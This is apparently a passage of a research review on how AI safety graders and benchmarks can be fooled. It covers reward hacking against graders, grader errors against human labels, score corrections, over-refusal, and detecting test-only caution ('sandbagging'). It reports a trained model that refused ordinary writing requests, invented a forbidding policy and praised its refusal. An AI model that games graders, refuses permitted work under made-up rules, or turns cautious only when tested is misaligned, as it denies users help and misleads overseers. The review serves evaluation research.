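Dev and colleagues tried four graders on four benchmarks, and none was reliable on all of them. On HarmBench, the four graders on average gave the expected verdict on 50% to 62% of replies with altered spacing or indentation and 72% of paraphrased replies. The researchers conclude that layout affects graders more than wording does. But the average for identical copies was only 68%, so much of the shortfall was there before any change of layout. On another safety benchmark, the graders did worse on paraphrases (58%) than on changes of layout (73% to 83%). The samples were also small, with about ten replies for most benchmarks. The researchers' tool is more useful than these first results because evaluators can run it on their own graders with larger samples.

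### Training against the grader that later scores the model

Researchers wrote all of these additions by hand, but a model could pick up similar phrasing by accident if its provider trains it against the grader that later scores it, through the overfitting described earlier. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several replies to each prompt, a grader scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring kinds of reply more likely. If harmful replies that open with an apology score slightly better than other harmful replies, training will make those openings more common.

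*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) expresses the problem as a sum:

grader's score = true quality + bias + noise

Training raises the overall score, which it can do by improving the replies or by giving them more of whatever the grader is biased towards. The second is called reward hacking.

A model can learn a trick only if it sometimes produces it by chance. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) describes an experiment with a deliberately flawed grader. The model being trained began to exploit the flaw after the grader had accepted about 300 flawed answers. A model without preparatory training on such answers produced only 5 of them in 76,800 attempts and never learned to exploit the flaw. Safety-trained models often apologize or partially refuse, so these responses would probably turn up quickly in training.

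The clearest example of learned phrasing comes from an experiment on general quality, not safety. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained small models against graders that reason before giving a score. One model learned to refuse ordinary writing requests, invent a policy that forbade them, and praise its own refusal. These replies scored highly with the training grader and with a stronger grader not used directly in its training. On a separate creative-writing benchmark with a different grader, the model beat the baseline about 90% of the time. Liu and colleagues rewrote the stronger grader's instructions to target the trick, but the grader still missed it. A better rubric may therefore fail against phrasing learned over a long training run, even if it stops a fixed sentence. Models trained from two other starting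 points did not do as well, so the result may be unusual.

Similar optimisation can happen without training. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes a program that automatically revised a model's prompt to raise its score. The program detected that the grader gave extra weight to certain terms and changed the prompt so that every explanation opened with a standard passage full of them. Providers that tune their system prompts this way could raise their safety scores without making their models safer.

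Training data can create a related bias. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained small models on text from three larger ones, then used the larger models as graders. In two of the three pairings, each grader clearly favoured the small model trained on its own text, while the third pairing showed almost no such effect. A provider that trains on text from a popular model may therefore get an inflated score when an evaluator uses that model as the grader.

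Training against a safety grader can still make a model much safer. Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *Jev-as-a-Reward*, trained two small models against a commercial grader that returns a probability of harm. When the reward also included helpfulness, the attack success rate on HarmBench for one model fell from 28.7% to at most 3.3%, as measured by a different grader. Harm that the training grader confidently passed as safe decreased in all 11 runs that used its probability as the reward, and the decrease was statistically clear in seven. In most runs, however, harm that the grader could detect decreased faster, so the harm it missed made up a growing share of the remaining harm.

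That shift makes the grader less accurate on the trained model. Suppose a model gives 1,000 replies, of which 300 are harmful, and the grader misses 30 of those. After training, 50 are harmful and the grader misses 15. The model is far safer, but the grader's catch rate has fallen from 90% to 70%. Ignoring false alarms, the grader now flags 35 replies, and an evaluator who corrects for missed harm with the old catch rate will estimate 39 harmful replies instead of 50. The outcome was worse when Lee and colleagues reduced the reward to a safe-or-unsafe verdict, because the amount of harm that the grader confidently missed then rose in both runs.

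A better grader limits the problem but doesn't remove it. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer medical and scientific questions and checked their progress with a panel of three leading models. Of the rubric points that the training grader newly credited, the share rejected by the whole panel rose from 39% to 65% in medicine with a weak grader, but stayed between 15% and 21% with a strong one.

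The obvious precaution is to test with a different grader from the one used in training. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes how Qwen's developers trained a model against their own harm classifier, then kept that classifier out of the safety evaluation to avoid what they call a "metric hack". They used two other graders and published both results. One rated 98.1% of the trained model's replies safe, up from 64.7% before training, and the other rated 86.5% safe, up from 47.5%. Both results show a large improvement, but a provider that published only the first would report less than a seventh as many unsafe replies as one that published only the second.

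*Rubric Dropout* (2026) recommends regularly comparing the training grader with a stronger one from another model family, and treating a growing gap between their scores as a sign of reward hacking. This works only if the second grader does not make the same mistakes. Lee and colleagues found 30 harmful replies that their training grader had confidently passed before training. Two other harm classifiers each missed about half of them. If errors were independent, one of those classifiers would have missed about three. After training, human annotators identified ten more harmful replies that the grader had confidently passed. Lee and colleagues tested general-purpose graders, including some of the leading models, on these ten, and none caught more than one.

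## Graders checked against human labels

Graders also make mistakes when nobody has added a notice or changed a reply's tone. To count those mistakes, people have to label the same replies by hand. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) gathered 6,642 human labels on replies from jailbreak tests and compared them with the verdicts of four published graders, including HarmBench's classifier and a later version of Llama Guard.

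The researchers picked 100 HarmBench requests at random and gave them to four open models with between 1 billion and 32 billion parameters. They prompted each model in five ways, from the plain request to several automated attacks. Labellers rated the replies from 1 (clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and a rating of 3 or above counted as harmful. The ratings measured willingness to help, so instructions that would fail in practice could still count as harmful. The researchers labelled 2,370 replies themselves and used a labelling service for the rest. When they reviewed 90 of the service's assignments, they agreed with 95% of the verdicts.

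The main comparison used 2,746 of these replies, chosen so that half were harmful for each pairing of model and prompting method. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time on this set, and the four graders did only slightly better on average.

### Three reasons accuracy falls

Developers usually validate a grader on one fixed set of labelled replies, where it agrees closely with the human labels. Schwinn and colleagues argue that jailbreak tests differ from such a set in the prompting methods used, the models tested and the topics covered.

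Some prompting methods produce distorted text unlike the harmful replies a grader was trained on. On replies from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, one grader's AUROC ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 depending on the method. AUROC is the chance that a grader scores a random harmful reply above a random harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5. It doesn't depend on the cutoff between "safe" and "harmful", so a better cutoff would not have fixed this grader.

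The tested model affects a grader's accuracy because each model writes differently. HarmBench's classifier correctly labeled 45% of the Llama model's replies to plain requests and 58% of a larger Gemma model's replies to the same requests.

Subject matter has a similar effect, since subtle propaganda is harder to recognise than explicit violence. The four graders averaged 57% accuracy on all 100 requests (one caption in the paper gives 53%) and 70% on the 41 requests they graded most accurately. The 70% is probably too high, because the researchers used the same labels to choose those 41 requests and to measure accuracy on them. A test limited to easily judged requests could also leave out subtler harms.

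It is hard to predict how these effects combine. Plain requests were among the hardest cases to grade for the Llama model but much easier for the Gemma model, so an evaluator cannot use the same correction for a prompting method across every model.

Adding graders did not solve the problem either. On some requests the graders were nearly unanimous and mostly wrong. One grader's accuracy fell to 17% on replies that the other three all misjudged, but would have stayed near 50% if their errors had been independent.

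### Only flagged replies had human labels

Schwinn and colleagues ran a version of the StrongREJECT grader on every reply and sent people only the ones it marked harmful. They did this to save money, since most replies in a jailbreak test are refusals and some methods produce thousands of replies per request. Because no person saw the harmful replies that StrongREJECT marked safe, the study provides much evidence about false alarms but little about missed harm.

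People rated 1,437 of the 6,642 flagged replies harmful, or about 22%. The paper reverses the percentages, giving 78% harmful and 22% harmless. The counts are more believable because the paper also reports that the number of replies falls as the rating rises from 1 to 5.

The filter also makes graders look worse than they would on a whole test, because it removes most of the plain refusals that nearly any grader gets right. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) ran eight graders on 1,040 replies without such a filter. All eight agreed that 918 replies were harmless and 10 were harmful. They disagreed about the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 replies that a human annotator had labelled harmful. The "coin flip" in the filtered study's title therefore describes contested replies, though these can decide most of the score for a fairly safe model.

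### Errors in opposite directions

Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, used human labels on both flagged and unflagged replies, so the results also cover harm that the graders missed. Three people labelled each of the 596 replies, which HarmBench's developers had collected to validate their classifier. Gao compared the majority label with the verdicts of that classifier and of three small general-purpose models given a short rubric.

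The table gives the share of harmful replies each grader caught. Gao's figures for precision, recall and accuracy also determine the other two columns.

| Grader | Harmful replies caught | Harmless replies wrongly flagged | Measured harmful share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human majority | | | 45% |
| Trained classifier | 97% | 16% | 53% |
| Prompted model A | 65% | 13% | 36% |
| Prompted model B | 17% | 1% | 8% |
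| Prompted model C | 6% | 1% | 3% |

The classifier overstated the share of harmful replies because of false alarms, while the prompted models understated it because they missed harm. The contrast is less clear than Gao suggests, since model A also raised many false alarms. It was correct for 81% of the replies it labeled harmful, compared with 83.5% for the classifier.

HarmBench's classifier labeled 90% of these replies correctly, compared with 45% and 58% in the two conditions above. The filter explains part of the gap, and Gao's data came from the classifier's own validation set. An evaluator can infer little from a single accuracy figure about how a grader will do on a new set of replies.

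Gao recommends trained classifiers over prompted models, but this evidence is too limited to support a general rule. The prompted models were small, and Gao did not tune the rubric, which may account for some of the missed harm. In Wan and colleagues' experiment, a prompted model with explicit criteria agreed best with the human labels (Cohen's kappa of 0.81) and a trained classifier agreed worst (0.21). Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

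### Choosing a favourable grader

If graders disagree this much, a provider can lower its harmfulness score by choosing a different grader, without changing the model, its replies or the rubric. In Gao's table, the same replies are 53% or 3% harmful depending on the grader. Model C is not a credible safety grader, but Wan and colleagues also found large differences between graders used in published research.

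The comparison covered 520 replies from each of two older Llama models. Human labellers marked 4.2% of the first model's replies and 5.0% of the second's as harmful, a difference that chance easily explains. The eight graders' figures ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, with both extremes coming from the second model. HarmBench's classifier made the second model look safer, flagging 1.9% of its replies and 4.4% of the first's. OpenAI's moderation classifier made it look more dangerous, flagging 7.7% of its replies and 3.5% of the first's. Only the difference found with OpenAI's classifier remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. A provider with either model could have picked a grader that made it look safer than the other.

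An overall rate can also look about right by accident. Across both models, 48 replies were harmful and the moderation classifier flagged 58, but only 13 of those it flagged were harmful. It missed 35 harmful replies and flagged 45 harmless ones. Many of the false alarms were refusals that mentioned bombs or weapons.

A provider can also lower its reported harm rate by keeping the same grader and raising the cutoff for what counts as harmful. One prompted grader rated replies from 1 to 5. Counting ratings of 3 or more as harmful gave a harm rate of 4.6%, while counting only 5s, as some published studies do, gave 1.3%. A different grader's scores clustered at the ends of its scale, so moving the cutoff barely changed the result.

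Bad faith in a provider's choice of grader would be hard to show, because graders' disagreements are often about what counts as harm. When asked for fake news, one model wrote an absurd story about pirates. Two graders flagged it for violence and two treated it as parody, and both judgments are defensible. An unexplained choice would not stand out either. Wan and colleagues reviewed 76 research papers on red teaming and found that only five had developed their own definition of harm, while 23 gave none. Most of the others took a definition from earlier work or left it to the grader to decide what was harmful.

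These studies show that shopping for a grader would work, but none of them documents a provider doing it.

Wan's human labels came only from the first author, who sometimes could not tell whether a claim about an unfamiliar country was false. Another annotator might have found somewhat more or fewer than 48 harmful replies. But the differences between graders do not depend on those labels, because all eight graded identical text.

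### When two scores can be compared

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) ask when a difference between two attack success rates supports a claim that one system is safer. They treat each rate as an estimate of an underlying probability. That probability depends on what counts as success, which requests the test draws on and the conditions under which the model answers. They give two criteria and argue that a comparison is meaningful if it meets both.

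The first is conceptual coherence, which means that the two underlying probabilities must be worth comparing. They give the example of a medical trial that compares two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one. It is a similar mistake to compare two safety tests when one counts a single reply to each request and the other counts a failure if any of several hundred replies is harmful. If a model has a 1% chance of giving a harmful reply on each attempt, the chance of at least one harmful reply in 392 attempts is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or 98%. Both the 1% and the 98% could be reported as the "attack success rate".

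Repeated attempts also multiply the grader's false alarms. Suppose a model never gives a harmful reply and the grader wrongly flags 2% of replies at random. If the evaluator counts a request as failed when any of 100 replies is flagged, the model will fail 87% of requests. Schwinn and colleagues saw a similar effect with one small model, where the prompting method with the highest reported success rate had the lowest one after they adjusted for false alarms.

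The second condition is measurement validity, which means the test must measure what it claims to. Both requests and graders can fail this condition. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten supposedly harmful requests about politics from a published benchmark and found that answering only one of them would clearly break OpenAI's policy. Seven were borderline and two were harmless.

A grader can be equally accurate on two systems and still give an invalid comparison between them. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which half of each system's replies are harmful and the grader is right 80% of the time on both, yet the measured rates of harmful replies are 46% for the first system and 60% for the second. This happens if the grader catches 76% of the first system's harmful replies and wrongly flags 16% of its harmless ones, but catches 90% of the second system's harmful replies and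 wrongly flags 30% of its harmless ones. The researchers therefore ask evaluators to report a grader's errors separately for each tested system.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) objects that this diagnosis is qualitative and does not specify how large the gap in the evidence is or when more data would close it. Even a poor grader can also detect a large difference. In Wan's experiment, all eight graders gave one attack a higher success rate than another, by 58 to 91 percentage points depending on the grader. The warning applies mainly to close comparisons, such as a developer's claim to be slightly safer than a competitor.

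### Correcting a score for the grader's errors

An evaluator who knows how often a grader errs can try to correct the score. The simplest way is to multiply the measured share by the grader's precision, the proportion of flagged replies that are harmful. Gao suggests this for the trained classifier, where it works well, giving 53% × 0.835, or about 44%, close to the human figure of 45%. But this corrects only for false alarms, not for harmful replies the grader missed. For prompted model B, it would lower the score from 8.4% to 7.9%, even further from the true share.

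The correction by Rogan and Gladen deals with both kinds of error. Solving the formula for the measured share, u = h·s + (1 − h)·f, for the true share h gives

h = (u − f) / (s − f)

As before, s is the share of harmful replies that the grader catches, and f is the share of harmless replies that it wrongly flags. Subtracting f removes the flags the grader would raise if every reply were harmless. Dividing by s − f then adjusts for the harmful replies it misses.

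Suppose an evaluator measures 7.8%, as in the first section's example, and takes the grader's error rates from an earlier study of a different model, which reported s = 90% and f = 2%. The evaluator then calculates a corrected share of (7.8 − 2) / (90 − 2), or 6.6%. But if this model writes in a way that lowers s to 60%, the correct share is (7.8 − 2) / (60 − 2), or 10%. The measured 7.8% is the same in both cases, so the evaluator cannot tell from it that the borrowed rates are wrong.

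Testing more replies does not help. With 10,000 replies and the borrowed rates treated as exact, the usual 95% confidence interval would run from about 6.0% to 7.2%, which excludes the true value.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* reports a real case of this kind, though with biology exam questions rather than safety. One model was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than the other, but one grader's raw verdicts put the better model 12.7 points behind. A correction that used the same error rates for both models put it 33 points behind, with an interval from 19 to 49 points. The grader was much better at judging the weaker model's answers, and the correction magnified the resulting error.

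The correction divides by s − f, which statisticians call Youden's J, so a small s − f enlarges every error in the numerator. For Gao's trained classifier, s − f is about 0.81, so an error of one point in the measured share becomes 1.2 points after correction. For prompted model B, s − f is about 0.17 and the same error becomes six points.

False alarms also make it hard to measure how safe a safe model is. If only 1% of its replies are harmful, an error of one percentage point in the false-alarm rate f shifts the corrected share of harmful replies by about a point or more, which is as much as the evaluator is trying to measure.

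A provider can also influence the result through its choice of correction method. In the biology case, the same grader's verdicts put the first model anywhere from 33 points behind to 15 points ahead, depending on the method. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* recommends reporting s, f and s − f for each model with confidence intervals. If these values look poor, evaluators should weaken their claims rather than search for the most favourable estimate.

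### Labelling the system's own replies

Error rates measured on another system's replies don't establish how accurately the grader judges this system's replies. To find what share of this system's replies are harmful, people must label a random sample of them, taken from the same test and setup as the published score.

The simplest estimate ignores the grader and uses the share of the sample that people call harmful. For a sample of m replies, the margin of error at the usual 95% level is about

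± 1.96 · √(h(1 − h)/m)

If the sample contains no harmful replies at all, the true share could still be as high as about 3/m.

| Replies labelled | Margin if 10% are harmful | Upper limit if none are found |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | ± 5.9 points | 3% |
| 400 | ± 2.9 points | 0.75% |
| 1,000 | ± 1.9 points | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | ± 1.1 points | 0.1% |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many labels. A sample of 100 could not reliably distinguish the true 10% in the example from the mistaken 6.6%, but a sample of 1,000 would about 19 times in 20. Ruling out rare failures takes more labels. To support a claim that fewer than one reply in 1,000 is harmful, people would have to read about 3,000 replies and find no harmful ones.

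The grader can reduce this cost if the evaluator combines its verdicts with the human labels. A method known as prediction-powered inference starts from the human share in the sample and adjusts it by comparing the grader's results on the whole test and on the sample:

estimate = human share in sample + λ · (grader's share in whole test − grader's share in sample)

If the sample contains unusually few flagged replies, the estimate moves up. The weight λ depends on how well the grader's verdicts track the human labels. For a useless grader, λ approaches zero and the human share stays almost unchanged. In the running example, the grader that catches 90% of harmful replies would reduce the number of labels needed for a given margin by about 70%, and the one that catches 60% would reduce it by about 40%.

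The Rogan–Gladen correction needs a more accurate grader. Using it with the 60% grader would take about 38% more labels than ignoring the grader, according to the variance formula in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. Lee and colleagues, who derived that formula, also examined seven graders on a benchmark of human preferences between chatbots. None was good enough for corrected scores to beat human labels alone, though one was on an easier benchmark.

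Researchers disagree about whether prediction-powered inference or Rogan–Gladen is safer. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* shows that prediction-powered inference goes wrong when the share of bad answers differs between the labelled set and the test set, while Rogan–Gladen still works if s and f carry over. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* shows that s and f often do not carry over between models. Both problems come from using labels collected elsewhere, so labelling a random sample of the replies under test avoids them, apart from ordinary sampling error. The choice of method then depends mostly on efficiency, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* favours prediction-powered inference for that reason.

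The sample must include replies that the grader passed as safe, since a provider that has learned to suit the grader will have its harmful replies among them. In the example of 1,000 replies, the weaker grader flags 78 and passes 922, of which 40 are harmful. An evaluator who checks only the flagged replies will find 18 false alarms but none of the 40 harmful replies the grader missed. Labelling all 78 flagged replies and a random 200 of the rest would estimate the true share of harmful replies to within about 2.3 percentage points, compared with 3.0 for a simple random sample of 278.

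*Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) used roughly this kind of check. Two safety experts labelled a random sample of 270 replies, nearly a fifth of the test, drawn in fixed proportions from its different parts. The grader missed harm in 26 replies and raised 10 false alarms. The study reports error rates of 9.6% and 3.7%, which are shares of all 270 replies. The correction formula instead uses missed harm as a share of harmful replies and false alarms as a share of harmless ones, both of which are about 13%.

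Human labels contain errors too. If 1% of a model's replies are harmful and labellers also wrongly mark 1% of the harmless ones as harmful, the share they label harmful will be about twice the true share. Having two people label each reply and settle their disagreements reduces this error but roughly doubles the cost.

An evaluator can reuse the same human-labelled replies to test any number of graders and publish each one's errors, which would expose a provider that had picked a lenient grader. A new version of the model needs new labels, because the grader may be more or less accurate on its replies than on the old ones.

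## Making a model more cautious during the test

Human labels can correct a grader's mistakes, but they can't show that a model was cautious only during the test, for example because the provider later removed a cautious system prompt. Researchers created all the cautious setups described below for experiments or development, and none of their studies documents a provider using one only to pass a test.

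### Why refusing more raises a safety score

Many safety tests contain only harmful requests, so a model that refused everything would get the best possible score. On HarmBench, its attack success rate would be 0%. Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *XSTest* that such a model would be harmless but useless. They wrote 250 safe questions that resemble unsafe ones, and 200 unsafe questions for contrast. For example, they paired a question about killing (stopping) a Python process with one about killing a person.

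In their results, Meta's Llama 2 fully refused 38% of the safe questions with its original system prompt and 14% without it. On the unsafe questions the rates were 99.5% and 97.5%, so a test with only unsafe questions would have shown little effect from the prompt. Meta later removed the prompt, partly in response to these findings. A safety prompt for a Mistral model was more useful, raising full refusals of unsafe questions from 23.5% to 87.5% and of safe questions from 0.8% to 9.6%.

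Signal detection theory, a method from psychology, separates a model's skill at telling unsafe requests from safe ones from its general willingness to refuse:

d′ = z(U) − z(S)

c = −½ · [z(U) + z(S)]

U is the share of unsafe requests the model refuses, and S is the share of safe requests it refuses. The function z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A higher d′ means the model better separates unsafe requests from safe ones, and a lower c means it refuses more of both.

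Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, measured c and d′ for 13 models under eight kinds of system prompt. Every model had a lower c with prompts that stressed refusal than with prompts that stressed direct answers (0.30 against 0.55 on average). Differences in d′ were much smaller and varied between models. If d′ stays at its average of about 2.4, this change in c raises refusals of unsafe requests from 74% to 81% and refusals of safe ones from 4% to 7%. A test containing only unsafe requests would show over a quarter fewer failures, even though the model is no better at telling unsafe requests from safe ones.

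The direction of this effect is more certain than its size. A small open model labelled the replies, and its final labels matched a human rater's on only 69% of a sample. The three leading models in the study each answered only 28 to 30 requests under a given prompt. However, a separate experiment had a similar result. In *PsychoSafe* (2026), a system prompt raised one model's refusals of XSTest's unsafe questions from 59.0% to 78.5%, and its refusals of the safe ones from 13.2% to 24.0%. By the formulas above, d′ rose only from about 1.3 to 1.5, while c fell from 0.44 to −0.04.

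### Reporting over-refusal beside the safety score

Publishing the over-refusal rate alongside the share of harmful responses makes extra caution visible, because a provider that lowers that share by refusing more requests of every kind will also raise its over-refusal rate. China's national test for chatbots sets thresholds for both.

XSTest is small. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) automated the writing of such questions and produced 80,000 of them. One language model rewrote harmful prompts into harmless ones that still looked dangerous, and three others voted on which were safe enough to keep. About 1,000 of these prompts form a hard subset that several leading models of the time refused. Another 600 prompts are harmful and serve to detect models that answer everything. Among the 32 models tested, those that refused more harmful prompts also tended to refuse more harmless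 ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89.

Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, found almost no such relationship, with a correlation of −0.03 between over-refusal and harmful compliance across 21 open models. One small Qwen model did well on both measures, while Airavata, an Indian model, refused 40.7% of harmless prompts and still gave harmful replies to 11.7% of toxic ones. The studies disagree partly because they counted different things. Al Hasan and Biswas looked for harmful content, so they counted a harmless answer to a toxic prompt as a success even if the model had not refused.

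Comparisons between models can hide the trade-off because models differ in skill as well as strictness. A provider that adds a cautious prompt keeps the same model, so the experiments that changed only the prompt are more relevant.

Over-refusal figures can miss added caution. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, ran ten public test suites on six commercial models in August 2026 and found the older over-refusal suites close to saturated. If a model answers nearly all of the safe questions because they are easy, making it moderately more cautious may not change the figure. Jordan also recorded blocks by the providers' classifiers separately from the models' refusals. A provider could make these classifiers stricter for a test without changing the model or its system prompt.

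A cautious model can also avoid a request without refusing it. In Gupta and Tanwisuth's experiment, prompts that favoured clarification raised the share of replies asking the user for more information from 32% to 47%. A count of refusals would miss this change. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) does better by reporting each kind of response separately. Of 100,000 real user prompts, the Beam model refused 2.3%, steered away from another 1.1% and asked for clarification on 1.1%.

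The evaluator also has to use the same setup for both measurements. A provider that knows which test is running could add the cautious prompt for harmful requests and remove it for harmless ones. Mixing the two kinds in random order would make this harder. Even then, a high over-refusal rate shows only that the tested system is strict, and it may be just as strict with customers.

### What the benchmarks have in common

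In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (August 2026), Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues examined this trade-off on a larger scale, then looked directly for caution that appears only during tests. Two of the four authors were independent researchers, and two were from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. The team collected replies from 192 models to eight benchmarks with 5,255 prompts in total.

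Item response theory comes from the study of human exams. It estimates how able each test-taker is and how hard each question is from the same table of right and wrong answers. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used this version:

P = σ(a(θ − b))

P is the probability that a model gives the reply the benchmark rewards, which is a refusal for most of the harmful requests. The model's ability is θ (theta), and the prompt's difficulty is b. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. When θ equals b, P is 50%. The discrimination, a, is how sharply the prompt separates models by ability. When θ is one unit above b, P is 73% if a = 1 and 95% if a = 3.

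On a test of harmful requests, "ability" therefore mostly means strictness, and a "hard" prompt is one that only strict models refuse. Unlike plain pass rates, θ values can be compared between models that answered different sets of prompts.

Estimating how well each of thousands of prompts separates models is difficult with fewer than 200 models. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split the models into two halves, fitted each half separately, and took the 25 AdvBench prompts that separated models best in one half. In the other half, these prompts kept only 28% of their apparent ability to separate models. Adding assumptions that rule out extreme values raised this to 68%.

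They then estimated each model's ability on each benchmark and looked for groups of benchmarks that rose and fell together. Three groups explained 77% of the variation between models, compared with 47% for a single "safety" ability:

- **Refusal strictness.** HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and a benchmark of harmful requests in literary styles belong together. The hard subset of OR-Bench sits at the opposite end of the same scale. Its correlations with HarmBench and SORRY-Bench ranged from −0.67 to −0.77, so models that scored well on refusing harmful requests tended to score badly on answering harmless ones.
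- **Truthfulness.** TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer form a group almost unrelated to strictness.
- **Contextual harm.** AdvBench and a set of health questions form a group moderately related to strictness.

The trade-off is the best supported of these results because it also appeared when the researchers fitted all the prompts together. The number of groups is less certain, because one of their criteria gave two groups. AdvBench and the health questions were also the only benchmarks the researchers graded by matching keywords, so the third group may partly reflect how models word their refusals.

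Averaging the benchmarks would hide the trade-off. Five of the eight benchmarks test how a model handles harmful requests, and only one tests over-refusal. If those six were weighted equally, a model that refused everything would score 83%, ahead of a model that handled 80% of both kinds of request correctly. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues therefore recommend reporting each ability separately and justifying the weights in any average.

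### A second look through HELM Safety

HELM Safety, a leaderboard run at Stanford, combines five datasets into one score. In an October 2026 audit, *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues asked whether four of the datasets measure a single tendency to refuse harmful requests. On three of the four, models passed 92% to 94% of prompts on average, which left too little variation to analyse. The exception was HarmBench, where models passed 67% on average.

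Item response models can sometimes separate systems near the top of a scale. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) reports that 67 of 77 models scored above 95% on one of the three saturated datasets, with estimated abilities from 1.2 to 6.1. But two models with scores of 95.7% and 99.9%, nearly five units apart in estimated ability, differ on only about 42 of 1,000 replies, and grader errors could easily account for that many.

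Stewart and colleagues then tested how well different versions of the theory predicted held-out HarmBench results. The prediction error (log-loss, where lower is better) was 0.322 for the best version with a single ability. It fell to 0.258 with separate abilities for direct requests, requests with added context, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text. Whether a model reproduces a song or a book depends largely on what it memorised, which has little to do with recognising danger. Without the copyright prompts, a second ability still improved the predictions, but by much less.

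Copyright prompts make up a quarter of this version of HarmBench, so a provider could raise its score considerably by prompting its model to be cautious about copyright, without changing any dangerous replies. Counting how many harmless requests the model refuses might not reveal this unless some of those requests were about songs or books.

### Looking for an implausible pattern of replies

Over-refusal tests cannot show whether a model is strict only during the test. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tried to detect this from the pattern of replies, using l_z, a statistic that psychologists introduced in 1985. The statistic measures person fit, meaning how plausible a test-taker's answers are for someone of their estimated ability. For example, a student who solves the hardest problems and fails the easiest ones may have copied some answers. A corrected version of l_z can also detect people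 who "fake good" on questionnaires, according to *Confidence in mathematics is confounded by responses to reverse-coded items*.

Suppose two models each answer five harmful requests and refuse three. If the prompts have equal discrimination, both models get the same estimated ability and therefore the same predicted chance of refusing each prompt.

| Prompt | Chance of refusal | Model A | Model B |
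|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 90% | refuses | complies |
| 2 | 80% | refuses | complies |
| 3 | 60% | refuses | refuses |
| 4 | 40% | complies | refuses |
| 5 (hardest) | 30% | complies | refuses |

Their safety scores are identical, but model B fails the easy prompts and passes the hard ones. The calculation has four steps.

1. Take the probability of each thing the model actually did and add the natural logarithms. For model A this is ln 0.9 + ln 0.8 + ln 0.6 + ln 0.6 + ln 0.7 = −1.71. For model B it is ln 0.1 + ln 0.2 + ln 0.6 + ln 0.4 + ln 0.3 = −6.54. The corresponding probabilities of the whole pattern are 18% and 0.14%.
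2. Work out the average total for models of this ability, which is the sum of P ln P + (1 − P) ln(1 − P) over the five prompts. Here it is −2.78.
3. Work out how much the total normally varies. The variance is the sum of P(1 − P)[ln(P/(1 − P))]², or 0.97, and its square root is 0.99.
4. Subtract the average from the model's total and divide by that square root.

This gives l_z = (−1.71 + 2.78)/0.99 = 1.1 for model A and (−6.54 + 2.78)/0.99 = −3.8 for model B. A strongly negative value means the pattern is surprising. Real tests need many more than five prompts.

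In practice θ is estimated from the same replies, which makes the pattern look somewhat more plausible than it should. Sinharay (2026) explains in *Simplicity Above Elegance* that estimating θ makes l_z vary less than a standard normal variable, so textbook cutoffs flag too few people. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues avoided this problem by taking the cutoff from their own data. They flagged any model scoring below −0.87, the value that separated the lowest tenth of 171 models running normally. The textbook cutoff for the lowest tenth is −1.28.

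### Caution applied to some of the test

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues gave models a system prompt saying that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible, so that the extra caution would appear only during the test. They call the result "sandbagging", a word that more often refers to hiding a capability. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) uses the word in that more common sense and cites earlier evidence that a model's handlers can shape its evaluation scores.

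The researchers wrote three versions of the prompt: a plain one, one that gave the model a persona, and one that offered an incentive. The caution applied to the whole test, only to the model's weakest category of harm, or only to requests with a trigger phrase. The test consisted of 196 direct requests from HarmBench. The check used only the replies and each request's published difficulty and discrimination, without a normal run of the same model for comparison.

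The table shows how many runs l_z flagged.

| Where the model was cautious | Plain prompt | Persona | Incentive | Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest category only | 10 of 11 | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 90% |
| With a trigger phrase only | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 97% |
| Every request | 2 of 11 | 2 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 35% |

Selective caution produces a pattern like model B's. The model suddenly refuses hard requests in one category while still complying with easier requests elsewhere. The check caught at least 80% of these cases under every version of the prompt, while wrongly flagging 10% of normal models. But the samples were small. With 8 of 10 runs flagged, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 97%. Cutting the test to 100 requests made little difference for the plain prompt when the caution covered one category or the whole test.

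### Caution applied to every request

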